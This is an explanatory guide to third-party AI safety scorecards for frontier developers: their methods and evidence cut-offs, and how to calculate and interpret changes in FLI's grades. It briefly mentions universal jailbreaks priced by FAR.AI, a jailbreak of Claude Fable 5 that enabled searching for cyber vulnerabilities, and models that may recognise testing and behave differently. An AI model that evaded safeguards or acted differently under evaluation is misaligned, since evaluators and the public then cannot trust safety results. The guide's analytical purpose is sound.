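# Why safety scores for frontier AI developers change, and how to read them

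## What AI safety scores are and who publishes them

AI safety scores are grades, percentages or rankings that outside groups give to the companies that develop the most capable AI models, or to the models themselves. Research institutes, campaigning nonprofits and commercial testing firms publish them, usually as scorecards that compare several developers. The scores change fairly often, and some of the causes have little to do with how safely the developers work.

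The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology and has long pressed for stronger action on AI. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of seven outside experts graded nine developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

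The headline of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* was entirely about the low top grade, and that of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* mentioned it after Anthropic's first place. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition and that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Mistral, which came last with an F, told Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. That may not excuse the F, since Mistral has also published no policy on severe risks, but the complaint does raise the question of what exactly FLI was grading.

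### Conduct, written policy and test behaviour

Raters, the organisations that produce scorecards, score three different things. FLI mostly grades a company's conduct, such as whether it tests models for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test them before release, protects whistleblowers and reports incidents. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores only the text of a developer's safety framework, the published policy on how it will identify and handle severe risks. Testing groups score the model itself by sending it requests or tasks and counting how often it does something harmful. These categories are easy to confuse because FLI also includes some framework analysis and some test results in its index. A good result in one category is weak evidence about the other two.

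FLI ranked Google DeepMind third of nine, ahead of Meta and well ahead of xAI. Yet according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a 29 July post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, an attacker could break the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro model for under $300. Breaking a model here means finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable trick that gets past its safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters on its inputs and outputs. For two of the four models it attacked, FAR.AI found no such trick and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These results don't contradict FLI's ranking, because FLI's panel weighed governance, lobbying, research and much else, while FAR.AI tested only how well models resist jailbreaks.

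A developer can score relatively well on its safety framework without following it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks of twelve developers for SaferAI. xAI had the second-highest score on risk modelling, which means writing out how a model could lead to a catastrophe, though its score was only 31% and no developer did well. But xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues cite this case as a limit of their method. They also note that they check whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good, so a developer could score well for defining danger thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything.

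FLI's reviewers called Alibaba Cloud's results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, "stronger than expected", but the company has published no safety framework, did not answer FLI's survey, and got an F for risk assessment. Good benchmark results also don't settle how a model behaves once the public is using it. OpenAI's models were among the best on the benchmarks in the index, but the reviewers marked the company down over a lawsuit in which the family of Adam Raine alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. One reviewer thought that passing safety benchmarks amounted to "basic functionality".

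### System cards, frameworks, flagships and outside reviewers

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Raters of company conduct rely heavily on these cards, though FLI concedes that it cannot verify them and has to assume they are truthful. Many models come without one. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine of those 31 had results out by launch. The companies may have tested other models without publishing the results.

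A safety framework is a developer's standing promise about all the severe risks it expects to face, whereas a system card covers one model at one moment. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, and eleven other companies have followed. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces much of the growth to an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. Four more joined later.

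SaferAI's ideal framework uses if-then rules. If a model's dangerous abilities reach a stated threshold, protections of a stated strength must be in place, and if the developer cannot provide them, it pauses development or deployment. A framework's wording also has some legal weight, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

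A flagship model is the one a developer presents as its main or most capable product, and raters often use it to represent the whole company. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists one model for each company, such as o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Grok 3 for xAI. But developers sell many models at once, and the flagship's documentation and test results may not apply to the smaller ones.

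In an external review, an outside body examines a developer's tests, claims or conduct. FLI distinguishes between outsiders testing a model themselves before release and outsiders checking the quality and accuracy of the developer's own tests. A review is an audit only when the reviewer checks against a stated standard. FLI's panel found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR that also raises doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

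### The main scorecards

Of the scorecards readers are most likely to encounter, four rate companies. FLI's index is the broadest. It groups 37 indicators (specific items, such as bug bounties or the quality of a whistleblowing policy) into six domains, and averages experts' grades into an overall grade. SaferAI rates companies on 65 criteria that its researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and it gives less credit for a phrase like "we may consider" than for "we will". AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Stein-Perlman (2024), who described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as "unincorporated, unfunded". In a later post, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

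The fourth, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers only disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) updated it in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It has 100 indicators of what developers reveal about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products build on. In principle, a company could score well by being candid about a dangerous product.

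The other three rate models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, so that a model can't come top by refusing everything. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers misuse, safeguards and the behaviour of agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Whitehead (2026) described the tracker as new on 2 December in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks safeguards by the estimated cost of defeating them.

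| Scorecard | Who runs it | What it scores | Evidence | Scale | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, US nonprofit | Company conduct, with some framework analysis and test results | Public documents, news reports, benchmarks, a company survey | Letter grades, A+ to F | Twice a year |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI, French nonprofit (Stelling and colleagues) | Wording of safety frameworks | The frameworks alone | 0–100% | Occasional; last updated July 2026 |
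| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman, an individual | Company actions on extreme risks | Public information | 0–100% | Last updated September 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Wan and colleagues, at Stanford and other universities | How much developers disclose | Reports that companies submit or the researchers compile | 100 indicators | Three editions since October 2023 |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Artificial Analysis, testing firm | Refusal of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | Five sets of tests | One combined score; higher is better | Live leaderboard since December 2026 |
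| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, testing firm | Misuse, safeguards and agents' behaviour | 17 benchmarks of its own | A separate result for each benchmark; on the main ones, lower is better | With new model releases |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI, US nonprofit | Safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Automated attacks | Estimated dollars to find a universal jailbreak; higher is better | As new models ship |

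The scales run in different directions, so a higher score is better from Artificial Analysis but usually worse from Gray Swan. The differences in evidence matter more. Raters of companies depend mainly on what developers choose to publish, and FLI admits that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Model testers avoid that problem but have to decide which version of a product to test. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, to imitate a motivated attacker. Mistral's objection would apply to those tests too, because a customer who adds good filters has a safer system than the one tested, although an attacker would leave the filters off.

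### How company scorecards began

Regular scoring of companies on overall safety began in 2024, following two related efforts in autumn 2023. On 18 October, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) announced ratings of ten companies on transparency only. Nine days later, the UK government published 42 best practices for developers ahead of its AI Safety Summit, and six companies released their safety policies the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then scored each policy against the list in a rapid, one-off exercise. They gave two points for meeting a practice, one for maybe meeting it and none for failing to meet it, then converted the totals into percentages and letter grades.

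Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the co-authors, launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. He told commenters that he had originally wanted the site to get attention but had realised some weeks earlier that it was not on track to do so. He thought a version designed for attention would have a credible organisation behind it and recognisable experts doing the scoring, and he expected someone to fill that gap soon. SaferAI published its first ratings that year, with marks out of five, as its announcement *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains. In November 2024 the Future of Life Institute published its first index, in which seven experts graded six companies. The index did get attention, and Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* is a fair sample of the coverage.

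### Questions to ask when a score changes

Meta's rise and xAI's fall in July 2026 could each have several causes. A reader can narrow them down by asking, in this order:

1. How old is the evidence? FLI stopped collecting on 3 June 2026, its evidence cut-off, so nothing a company did after that day could affect its July grade.
2. How big is the change in the underlying number, and which domain did it come from?
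3. Did the rater change its scoring method, meaning its indicators, weights, graders, grade boundaries or tests?
4. Did the developer rewrite its safety framework?
5. Did the developer release a new model, and could that model have recognised that it was probably being tested and behaved differently as a result?
6. What did the developer add to its latest system card, and what did it drop?
7. Have audits, investigations or incidents turned up anything that the developer had not reported?
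8. Do other scorecards show the same movement, and are they scoring the same thing?
9. How much of the change is left for the company's own conduct to explain?

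## Checking how old the evidence behind a score is

A published score has up to four dates: the evidence cut-off, the day the rater published it, the day the rater last updated it, and the day somebody quotes it. The cut-off matters most, but it is often the hardest to find. eWeek quoted FLI's grades on 9 August 2026, about a month after they came out. FLI had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the evidence behind the grades was at least 67 days old when eWeek quoted them.

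FLI gives its evidence cut-off under "Data Collection" in its methodology summary. Its report covers name only the month of publication, so finding the exact day requires another source. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), an FLI press release, announced the Winter 2025 edition on 2 December, and Axios covered the Summer 2026 edition on 7 July. A website-only scorecard may show its last update on the page. If not, another rater may have noted it, as FLI's July report does for SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch.

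### What FLI's last two editions could have covered

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its Winter 2025 edition on 8 November 2025, 24 days before publication. It warned in a note that the grades did not cover four new models: Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.1 from xAI. GPT-5.1 came out four days after the cut-off. The four companies held the top four places in the ranking, and by publication day each had released a newer model than the panel had graded.

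For the Summer 2026 edition the gap grew to 34 days. A cut-off is only the latest date the evidence could have, and much of the evidence for this edition was older. The Future of Life Institute chose the companies partly from a leaderboard as it stood on 11 April, sent out its survey on 20 April, and collected benchmark results on 14, 15 and 31 May. It graded Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.8 had come out on 28 May, six days before the cut-off. It graded xAI on several models, using benchmark results from Grok 4.3 but risk assessment evidence about Grok 4.1, whose model card dates from November 2025.

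The introduction to the same report discusses the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and the later restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model, both of which came after FLI had sent the evidence to its reviewers. The reviewers may have had some of this news in mind while grading, but their evidence sheets did not cover it. Someone who reads about Fable 5 on page 7 could easily assume that the panel had graded it.

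### Models released since 3 June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest grades in the current edition, and both have replaced their flagships several times since the cut-off:

- Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it automatically hands certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.
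- OpenAI began a limited preview of a new flagship on 26 June, which it announced in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).
- Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 by about the end of July. It came within half a point of Fable 5 on one coding benchmark, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.
- Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around early September, going by Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, who put it two months before its successor.
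- OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September and followed it with the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*.
- Anthropic released its next pair on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on the version open to everybody.
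- OpenAI released two more models on 17 November, a date given by Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work.

By early December, each company had released at least three flagships that the current grades do not cover: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI. This count excludes Opus 5 and the cheaper models. Readers can make the same count for another developer by going through its release announcements from the cut-off onwards. FLI publishes twice a year, so a new edition may soon reset the count.

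The missing evidence could raise or lower a grade. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company had put Fable 5 through internal safety evaluations and outside adversarial testing before release, work that FLI's panel gives credit for. But Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says that on 12 June the US government barred non-US citizens from using the model, reportedly after Amazon found a jailbreak that let it search for cyber vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. FLI's panel might have seen the episode as a failure of safeguards, or given Anthropic some credit for its response. The July grade came out after these events, but it doesn't show which view the panel would have taken.

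### Scorecards that have fallen behind

Some scorecards are no longer updated. Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, and his companion site AI Safety Claims two weeks before that, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Anthropic's newest Opus model at the time was Opus 4.1. Nearly fifteen months later, AI Lab Watch's percentages still work as a record of how one informed person saw the companies in 2025. But they can't help explain why Meta rose and xAI fell between FLI's last two editions, because the site was last updated before either edition's cut-off.

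New scorecards can also rely on old ones. FLI still uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research as part of its evidence on existential safety. It adds research published since the list was last updated and work from companies AI Lab Watch never covered, so the list's age matters less than it otherwise would. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a scorecard has ended when it hasn't. FLI's July report mentions the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index but not the 2025 one, so someone relying on the report might think the index had stopped.

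For safety framework scores, the version of the document matters as much as the date. Stelling and colleagues say in a footnote that they scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. They re-scored companies that changed their frameworks during the assessment, but Anthropic's version 3 came out in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. Their paper ranks Anthropic first of twelve companies with 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI, and that lead could easily disappear once someone scores version 3.

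SaferAI also keeps ratings on its website, last updated in July 2026, so two SaferAI figures for the same company may date from very different times. Readers should check which version of the framework each figure refers to before comparing them.

### Old grades reported as new

On 3 December 2025, the day after FLI's Winter 2025 edition came out, the finance site Stocktwits ran a story on it, *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index* (Jain, 2025). The seven company grades in the story all match the July 2025 edition, and four of them are wrong for the Winter edition.

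| Company | FLI, July 2025 | Jain, 3 December 2025 | FLI, December 2025 | FLI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- | C | C |
| xAI | D | D | D | F |
| Meta | D | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not mentioned | D- | D- |

There are other signs that he was looking at the old edition. Jain uses the name Zhipu, as FLI did in July, and leaves out Alibaba Cloud, which FLI had only just added. He also uses a quote from Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, that appears on FLI's July page. He most likely opened the wrong page, an easy mistake because the editions have the same title and much the same layout.

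He reported in his headline that DeepSeek and Zhipu had failed, when both had received a D. Anyone who later used his figures as a baseline for the July 2026 grades would also get several changes wrong. Z.ai would seem to have risen from an F to a D-, when it had fallen from a D. Google DeepMind would seem to have improved, when its grade had stayed the same, and the falls at OpenAI and DeepSeek would not show up at all.

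A reader can catch this kind of error in a couple of minutes by opening the edition and comparing the grades, the number of companies and the date. The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 page now has a banner pointing to the July 2026 edition, and its July 2025 page links to the Winter edition further down. A downloaded PDF has no banner, so the date on its cover is the only warning.

### Which scores age fastest

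Results from tests of a model age fastest, because a new release can make them out of date in a day. They can also become outdated without a new release. By the time Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, it had developed a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, according to the Center for AI Safety. A test of the model's safeguards from 10 June would therefore have described a different product from the one on sale in July, though both were called Fable 5. Some results may be out of date before launch. Keverenge reported that after early testers complained about GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggested some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Those complaints were about usefulness, but a safety test on an early version would also miss any later changes.

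Scores for written policies usually stay accurate for longer, but not always. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy lasted about nine months. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised Anthropic for not training on user data. That praise was out of date the following month, when Anthropic changed its terms so that it would train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. FLI listed the change as a deterioration in December, more than three months later.

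Company structure changes most slowly. FLI credited Anthropic in both its July and December 2025 editions for being a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public benefit as well as profit. Governance scores can still go out of date. OpenAI, for example, moved to a new governance structure that FLI's reviewers had to assess in the December edition. But a six-month-old governance grade is probably still informative, whereas a jailbreak result of the same age may be for a model that few people still use.

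An overall grade mixes all of these. FLI's Risk Assessment domain covers how companies test their current flagships, and four of the nine indicators under Current Harms are benchmark results for particular models. The Governance & Accountability domain covers company structure and whistleblowing, which don't depend on a particular model. The three domains count equally towards the overall grade, so after a few new releases, part of that grade is badly out of date while the rest may still be accurate.

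### Dated editions and live leaderboards

Live leaderboards, such as those run by Artificial Analysis and FAR.AI, avoid some of this by adding new models as they come out. They are usually better for looking up a recent model but can be worse for tracking changes, because a rater who reruns a test may overwrite the earlier result without leaving a record of it. The Stocktwits error was easy to check only because FLI keeps its old editions online.

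A leaderboard's "last updated" date can also mislead, because the rater may have added one new model yesterday while the results for all the others are months old. The relevant date is when the rater tested the model in question, under the exact name and version shown.

The Future of Life Institute also faces this problem because it takes evidence from live leaderboards. For its choice of companies, it links to an archived copy of the leaderboard from 11 April 2026, and it gives a retrieval date for each set of benchmark results. Readers who expect to compare a live score later can save the page in a public web archive and note the date, the model version and the rater's description of the test.

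## Measuring a change in a grade and finding where it came from

Once the dates check out, the next step is to find the numerical score behind the letter grade. FLI's overall scores are averages of averages. A letter can change when the score has barely moved, or stay the same when it has moved a good deal. FLI publishes most of what a reader needs to tell these cases apart, though the reader has to do some subtraction.

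### How FLI turns evidence into a grade

The procedure below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Earlier editions worked in much the same way.

1. FLI's staff collect public evidence on each company. They also send the companies a survey about matters that companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing policies.
2. They arrange the evidence in grading sheets, one set per domain, and highlight anything that came from the survey.
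3. Reviewers read the sheets for the domains they know best and give each company a letter grade in each of those domains. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.
4. FLI turns the letters into numbers and averages them, which gives each company a score in each domain.
5. FLI averages the six domain scores with equal weight and turns the result back into a letter.

The numbers come from the US grade point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. FLI does not say how it converts an average back to a letter, but in its scorecards a company gets the highest letter whose value its average has reached. A C therefore runs from 2.00 to 2.29 and a C+ from 2.30 to 2.69. An F covers a much wider range than any other grade, from 0 to 0.69, so a company can double its score and still get an F.

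The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks reviewers to grade companies against fixed standards rather than rank them. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reprints the standards for the first edition. In Risk Assessment, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and a D meant assessments too weak to gauge the level of risk. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about which of these grades fits a company. The grading sheets also invited reviewers to use their own outside knowledge and colour-coded some differences between companies, which may have encouraged some ranking anyway.

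Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall grade, but Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, one Existential Safety indicator would count for 1/24 of the overall grade and one Information Sharing indicator for 1/60. Reviewers don't have to weight them evenly, so nobody outside the panel knows how much a single indicator counts.

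### The scores in every edition

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
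| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) | – |

The two 2025 columns come from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*. FLI's list of past editions dates the first edition to November 2024, but the report itself is dated 11 December. No Winter 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, when FLI's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition among its recent projects, so the July scores are the current ones.

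FLI's July scorecard uses arrows to show whether each grade has gone up or down. These can mislead because they track letter grades rather than the underlying scores. OpenAI has a downward arrow because its score fell by 0.03. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much and Alibaba Cloud's nearly four times as much, but neither has an arrow because neither crossed a grade boundary.

The rankings have a similar problem, because a small difference in score can move a company several places. Axios reported that Meta had climbed two places and xAI had dropped three. In December 2025, the companies in fourth to eighth place were all within 0.19 of each other, with Meta only 0.07 behind xAI. Meta's score rose in July, but it would have come fourth even if it had scored 1.10 again, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below that.

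DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's but got much less attention, since DeepSeek only slipped from seventh place to eighth. Its score had risen by 0.65 in the previous edition, so within a year it gained that much and lost most of it. DeepSeek may really have improved and then deteriorated that fast, but it seems at least as likely that much of the swing came from the evidence or the graders.

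### OpenAI's drop from C+ to C

OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026. A C+ starts at 2.30, so this small fall lowered the company's grade to below a C+.

How small it was becomes clearer from what a single reviewer can do. Suppose all seven reviewers grade a domain, and one of them raises a company by a full letter, say from a C to a B. The company's domain score goes up by 1/7, or about 0.14. The domain is a sixth of the overall score, so the overall score goes up by 1/7 ÷ 6, or about 0.024. That would have taken OpenAI from 2.28 to about 2.30 and almost certainly kept it at a C+. (FLI rounds its scores, so there is a slight chance of falling just short.)

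The example also assumes the largest possible group of graders, but FLI says not every reviewer graded every domain. The same change of mind would move the overall score by 0.033 if five people graded the domain, and by 0.056 if only three did.

Even FLI's report is inconsistent about the grade. The scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but the paragraph above it in the results chapter calls 2.28 a C+. The scorecard must be right, because it fits the published boundaries and because in December 2025 FLI gave Google DeepMind a C for a score of exactly 2.28 in Information Sharing. Someone who read only the paragraph would conclude that OpenAI's grade hadn't changed, while someone who read only the scorecard might think the company had become noticeably less safe. Neither conclusion is very well supported, because the overall score fell by only 0.03, which is too little to interpret, while several of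 the domain scores moved by much more.

### Large moves under a steady total

Anthropic's letter grade changed in all six domains over six months, but its overall score moved only from 2.67 to 2.66.

The Future of Life Institute published every domain score to two decimals in December 2025 but only letter grades for the domains in July 2026, so each change can only be calculated as a range. Anthropic's Risk Assessment score was 3.18 in December, and its C+ in July means a score between 2.30 and 2.69, so it fell by between 0.49 and 0.88. The table shows the same calculation for every domain, for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

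| Domain | Anthropic | Possible change | OpenAI | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B to C+ | −0.88 to −0.49 | B to C+ | −0.70 to −0.31 |
| Current Harms | C+ to B- | +0.27 to +0.56 | C- to C | +0.23 to +0.52 |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ to B- | +0.05 to +0.34 | C+ both times | −0.25 to +0.14 |
| Existential Safety | D to D+ | +0.08 to +0.47 | D to D+ | +0.30 to +0.69 |
| Governance & Accountability | B- to B | +0.18 to +0.47 | C+ to C | −0.54 to −0.25 |
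| Information Sharing | A- to B+ | −0.44 to −0.05 | B to B- | −0.30 to −0.01 |

Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ because it fell in two domains and rose in four, and the changes cancelled out. For readers who care mainly about how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, the Risk Assessment row is more useful than the total. Anthropic lost at least half a point there, which the overall grade does not show.

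OpenAI's Risk Assessment result can also be mistaken for progress. FLI reports that OpenAI "now leads" this domain because of its broader set of evaluations and its varied outside testing, but OpenAI's grade fell from a B to a C+. It took the lead because Anthropic, which had been ahead by 0.18, fell further. A company can take the lead in a domain, or in the whole index, because its score fell less than the others' did.

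The ranges are wide, and some letter changes may be trivial. Anthropic's rise in Safety Frameworks, for example, could be as small as 0.05. But the method shows which changes are certainly large, and checking seven or eight companies takes only a few minutes.

### How much depends on the reviewers

An average of a few reviewers' grades can change when the panel changes, even if none of the reviewers who stay change their minds. Eight reviewers graded the companies in December 2025 and seven in July 2026. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley left the panel, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined it. The other six served both times, which makes the two sets of grades easier to compare, but the swap could still have affected the averages.

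Suppose six reviewers give a company a C+ (2.3) in one domain in both editions. The two reviewers who leave after December each give it a B (3.0), so the December average is about 2.48. The newcomer gives it a C (2.0), so the July average is about 2.26. The company drops from a C+ to a C in that domain even though it has done nothing and no reviewer has changed their mind. Its overall score falls by about 0.036, slightly more than OpenAI's did.

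Some domain scores depend on very few graders. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) required at least three per domain for its Winter 2025 edition, and Current Harms probably had exactly three. FLI doesn't give the number, but readers can infer it from the scores. Each letter grade on FLI's scale converts to a number with one decimal place, and the average of three such numbers, rounded to two decimal places, always ends in 0, 3 or 7. All eight Current Harms scores end that way (2.43, 1.77, 2.10, 0.57, 1.00, 1.33, 1.67 and 1.43), which would be very unlikely with a larger group.

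With three graders, xAI's 0.57 can only be the average of two Fs and a C-, or of an F, a D- and a D. Readers can't tell from the published score whether the panel badly disagreed, as in the first case, or more or less agreed, as in the second.

Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute (FLI) can calculate a margin of error for the average grades, because that depends on how many people graded and how much their grades differed. FLI says it keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, and it doesn't publish the spread either. Confidentiality is a reasonable policy for a panel that grades powerful companies by name. FLI could still publish the number of graders and the highest and lowest grade in each domain, although with only three graders even that might reveal who gave a particular grade.

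Reviewers in FLI's July report seem to have disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. These approaches could easily lead to different letter grades.

The scores have no error bar, so a rough threshold has to serve instead. If one reviewer changes one grade by a full letter in a domain graded by three reviewers, the overall score moves by 0.056, so changes smaller than about 0.06 are best treated as no change. Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes in July 2026 were below this threshold, and Google DeepMind's change of 0.07 was barely above it. The threshold is not a confidence interval, and it doesn't account for several reviewers becoming stricter at once, which could move every company's score by more.

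Seven of the eight companies that appeared in both editions scored lower in July than before, and the average for the eight fell by 0.16. The fall may be deserved, since FLI's panel thought that the industry was going backwards, notably by weakening promises to pause development. But a stricter panel would produce the same pattern. It helps to compare a company's change with that average before looking for an explanation specific to the company.

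### Where xAI lost its points and Meta gained them

The changes in xAI's and Meta's scores are well above the noise that one reviewer could cause. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so xAI's overall drop of 0.52 equals a total drop of about 3.12 points across the domains. Meta gained 0.22 overall, or about 1.32 domain points.

| Domain | xAI | Possible change | Meta | Possible change |
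|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D to D- | −0.48 to −0.19 | D to D+ | +0.12 to +0.51 |
| Current Harms | F both times | −0.57 to +0.12 | D+ to D- | −0.63 to −0.34 |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ to D | −0.50 to −0.21 | D+ to C- | +0.08 to +0.37 |
| Existential Safety | F both times | −0.40 to +0.29 | F both times | −0.33 to +0.36 |
| Governance & Accountability | D to F | −1.20 to −0.51 | D to D+ | +0.02 to +0.41 |
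| Information Sharing | C to D | −1.20 to −0.91 | D- to D+ | +0.45 to +0.84 |

Current Harms accounts for at most 0.57 of the 3.12 points xAI lost, or 18%, because xAI already had an F in that domain in December, with a score of 0.57. With only the letter grade to go on, the limit would be about 0.7, since any F is below that. A reader who followed the news about xAI in early 2026 would probably expect a larger share. FLI's reviewers failed the company in Current Harms again over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale and that people had used it to undress people in photos, including minors. Those reports may also have made reviewers harsher in other domains.

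Most of the loss came from elsewhere. Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing together account for between 1.42 and 2.40 points, or 45% to 77% of the total. Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks certainly fell too, by smaller amounts. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including the lack of any data on whether its models can do AI research.

Meta's largest gain was probably in Information Sharing, where it had scored lowest of the eight companies in December. It also rose in Risk Assessment, where FLI says it had run more internal and external evaluations, and in Safety Frameworks, after publishing a more detailed policy. The rise in Governance & Accountability may have been tiny, because Meta's December score of 1.28 was just below the boundary for a D+.

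Meta's score in Current Harms fell by at least 0.34. Reviewers pointed to its record on children's safety, including a jury finding of $375 million. FLI had also just added two indicators to this domain, so the old and new scores don't measure quite the same thing. "Meta improves" is a fair summary of the total, but it leaves out the decline in the domain that covers harm the company's products have already done.

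### Did the survey make the difference?

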